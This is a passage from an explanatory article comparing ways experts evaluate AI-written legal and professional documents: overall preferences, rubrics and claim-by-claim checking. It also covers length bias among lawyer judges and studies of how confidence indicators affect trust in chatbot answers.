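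But pooling also strengthens any bias the lawyers share. In all 30 tasks, the excellent documents were the longest on average and the intermediate ones the shortest, with the excellent ones typically twice as long. Ranking the levels by word count alone would therefore have produced a correlation of 1.

Yang and colleagues' follow-up, which made the weaker document the longer one, gives a rough idea of how much of the preferences' advantage depends on length. Under their simple model, the excellent document would win 57.0% of comparisons if length favoured neither side (95% interval about 51% to 63%), not far from the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of judgements, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Even so, the results give little reason to think that preferences are much better than rubrics at identifying quality apart from length.

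### Why the preferences did better

Yang and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the preferences gave better results. Comparing two documents may be easier than scoring one. Experienced lawyers may also recognise qualities, such as persuasive force or strategic judgement, that are hard to write into a rubric. They add that the rubrics may have been a poor match for the qualities they varied, and that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they favoured longer documents.

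Some evidence suggests a poor match. When the researchers compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. They also examined five of the rubrics closely and found that most of the 84 items concerned qualities they had varied, but mainly completeness. A memo that analysed the same points more deeply might therefore score no higher.

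Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the higher-level document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. These results do not support the idea that preferences draw on expert intuition, because the most experienced lawyers should then have done best. However, the senior group had only seven lawyers, and their idea of quality may have differed from the one in the model's instructions.

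The speed of the lawyers' choices is also hard to interpret. In half of the pairs, the two documents differed by about 600 words or more, so a median of 1.9 minutes seems very short for a careful comparison. But each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so lawyers could have read slowly for the first comparison and then made the other two choices quickly, which the median would not show.

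### Whether the quality levels also differed in structure

Claude had the same formatting rules at every level: numbered sections with bold titles, plenty of tables and a closing element such as a summary. The researchers therefore did not intend the levels to differ in layout, although a document twice as long probably had more headings and list items.

Yang and colleagues tried to predict the lawyers' choices from word count, readability and the number of headings and list items. Their model had an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Always predicting that the lawyer would choose the longer document would have done about as well, so readability and formatting seem to have added little to the effect of length.

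The size of the length gap also mattered little. Lawyers chose the higher-level memo 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when it was more than 961. This fits lawyers simply choosing the longer memo, but they could also have been choosing the one with better analysis.

A rubric can offset length if it includes deductions. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the longer documents gained more points but also lost more. Average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones, while deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 and then 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3.

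GPT-5.4 scored excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks without the deductions, compared with 37% with them. Removing the deductions was an improvement only if the intended order was right. The levels describe what Claude was told to write, and nobody planted errors in the documents. If GPT-5.4 was deducting points for real mistakes, its flat scores may have been fairer than the intended ranking. Deductions barely changed the lawyers' own rubric scores, so they do not explain why those scores matched the intended order so poorly.

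Rubrics reduce the influence of layout because experts check whether a particular point is present, but layout can earn credit again if the rubric gives points for structure. A halo effect can still occur, especially when the criteria are broad. Padding raised all four criterion scores at NeurIPS, for example. The 4.7 minutes per document does not include the time experts spent writing and reviewing each rubric beforehand.

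### Checking one claim at a time

Enguehard and colleagues split an answer into separate claims, which they call Legal Data Points. They based the method on their interviews, in which one lawyer described comparing each sentence of an answer with the relevant section of the contract. An AI model lists the claims, then either a model or a lawyer marks each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adds anything important that is missing.

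One example answers a question about the payment terms in a service agreement. It contains two correct and relevant claims and one irrelevant claim, and it leaves out one important point. The scores are:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2/2 = 1

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2/3

Recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2/3

The relevance score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 2/3 here.

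Enguehard and colleagues tested whether the method helps lawyers agree by having two legal experts review 150 answers about commercial contracts. The experts scored each answer as a whole on five-point scales and also marked it claim by claim. With claim-by-claim marking, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, while agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 53% to 54%.

The improvement in correctness is encouraging but proves less than it seems to, because most of the answers were fully correct. If each expert gave full marks to a random 90% of the answers, they would agree at least 81% of the time. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two lawyers can accept the same false claim. Enguehard and colleagues wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers for another test but did not include them in the agreement test.

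Because agreement on relevance is low, padding can raise a memo's correctness score. The score excludes irrelevant claims, but a true and trivial claim raises it if the lawyer considers the claim relevant. A memo with four correct claims and one wrong one scores 0.8, and adding five obvious facts that the lawyer considers relevant raises this to 0.9. Many correct statements can therefore hide one serious error in the score, much as the long audit memos diluted evidence of fraud.

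Claim-by-claim checking still removes more presentation cues than the other methods. Listing the claims largely removes headings, bold type and the order of the argument, although citations and confident wording within a claim remain. In the lease example, a lawyer who has to mark "the last safe day is 12 October" as correct or incorrect has a direct reason to count the days, whichever version of the draft the claim came from.

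A list of claims can also hide problems. One of the interviewed lawyers stressed that a contract needs to be read as a whole, because one clause can change the meaning of another. A set of true statements can also support a bad conclusion. The list may be incomplete too. Enguehard and colleagues examined 212 errors that their system made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a long outdated model, and in 41 of them the list left out a claim that was in the answer. A reviewer who read only the list would have missed any mistake in those claims.

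When experts check each claim separately, the time they need depends on the number of claims. The two experts spent about three minutes per answer when they judged whole answers, most of which were short. An investment memo in Luo and colleagues' study had 54 claims on average, so even one minute per claim would take nearly an hour. Enguehard and colleagues propose saving time by having lawyers skip answers that their system scores highly. On the 150 contract questions, lawyers would have skipped 51 answers and saved about 30% of the reviewing time. But the experts' average correctness score for those 51 answers was 0.96 out of 1. The shortfall equals about two completely wrong answers, although it could also come from several smaller faults.

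### When the mark becomes another cue

A system that clears answers or marks claims also gives reviewers a new reason to trust them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such marks, called factuality indicators, on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. In June 2025, each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug as 500 mg twice daily, instead of 100 mg.

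Participants saw either no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how widely the sources agreed. The researchers varied high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, then asked participants to rate how accurate each answer seemed on a five-point scale.

Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers with high confidence and 3.62 for those with low confidence. Across the whole experiment, it averaged 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones. An arbitrary statement of confidence therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as being right did, though both effects were small. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This is reassuring, but of limited use to a reviewer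 who has to judge an answer before learning whether it is correct.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and they could not open the sources because they saw only a screenshot. A lawyer with the contract in front of her might pay much less attention to a label. But Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users suggest how a label could discourage checking. Some took confidence to mean the probability that an answer was right, while one assumed that a very confident system had already verified it. A lawyer who assumes that a "correct" tag means the answer has been verified may skip the check that the tag was supposed to help with.

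### Choosing a method for the decision

The table compares the methods as these studies used them. The times are not directly comparable because GDPval's graders had to read large files, while the contract answers were often only a sentence or two.

| Method | Presentation cues it reduces | Cues that remain | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice in GDPval | The model's name | Length, layout, citations and recognisable style | Over an hour per comparison |
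| Overall choice between legal documents | The intended quality level and, to some extent, differences in layout | Length, and any headings and citations that come with it | Median of 1.9 minutes per pair |
| Rubric | General polish, if the criteria are narrow | Completeness that comes with length, points for style, and halo effects | Median of 4.7 minutes per document, plus writing the rubric |
| Claim by claim | Headings, bold type, order and some padding | Citations, wording, and any tags on the claims | Grows with the number of claims |

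A company choosing a model to prepare presentations has good reason to use overall preferences, because its clients will see the whole presentation. A law firm deciding whether to send out a memo needs to know whether the deadline is right. It can't learn that from experts' preference for one draft over another, even if an arena statistically adjusts those preferences for style.

For important documents, it probably makes sense for the reviewer to first check the claims that could cause serious harm, without seeing confidence tags, and then read the finished document for its reasoning, omissions and clarity. Checking first might limit the halo effect, since she would have recorded her verdict on the deadline before she saw the layout. Asking for a separate accuracy rating did little to help Wu and Aji's crowd workers, but they rated whole answers and had no source to check. None of the studies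 here tested this sequence, and it would not help with a mistake in a claim she chose not to check.
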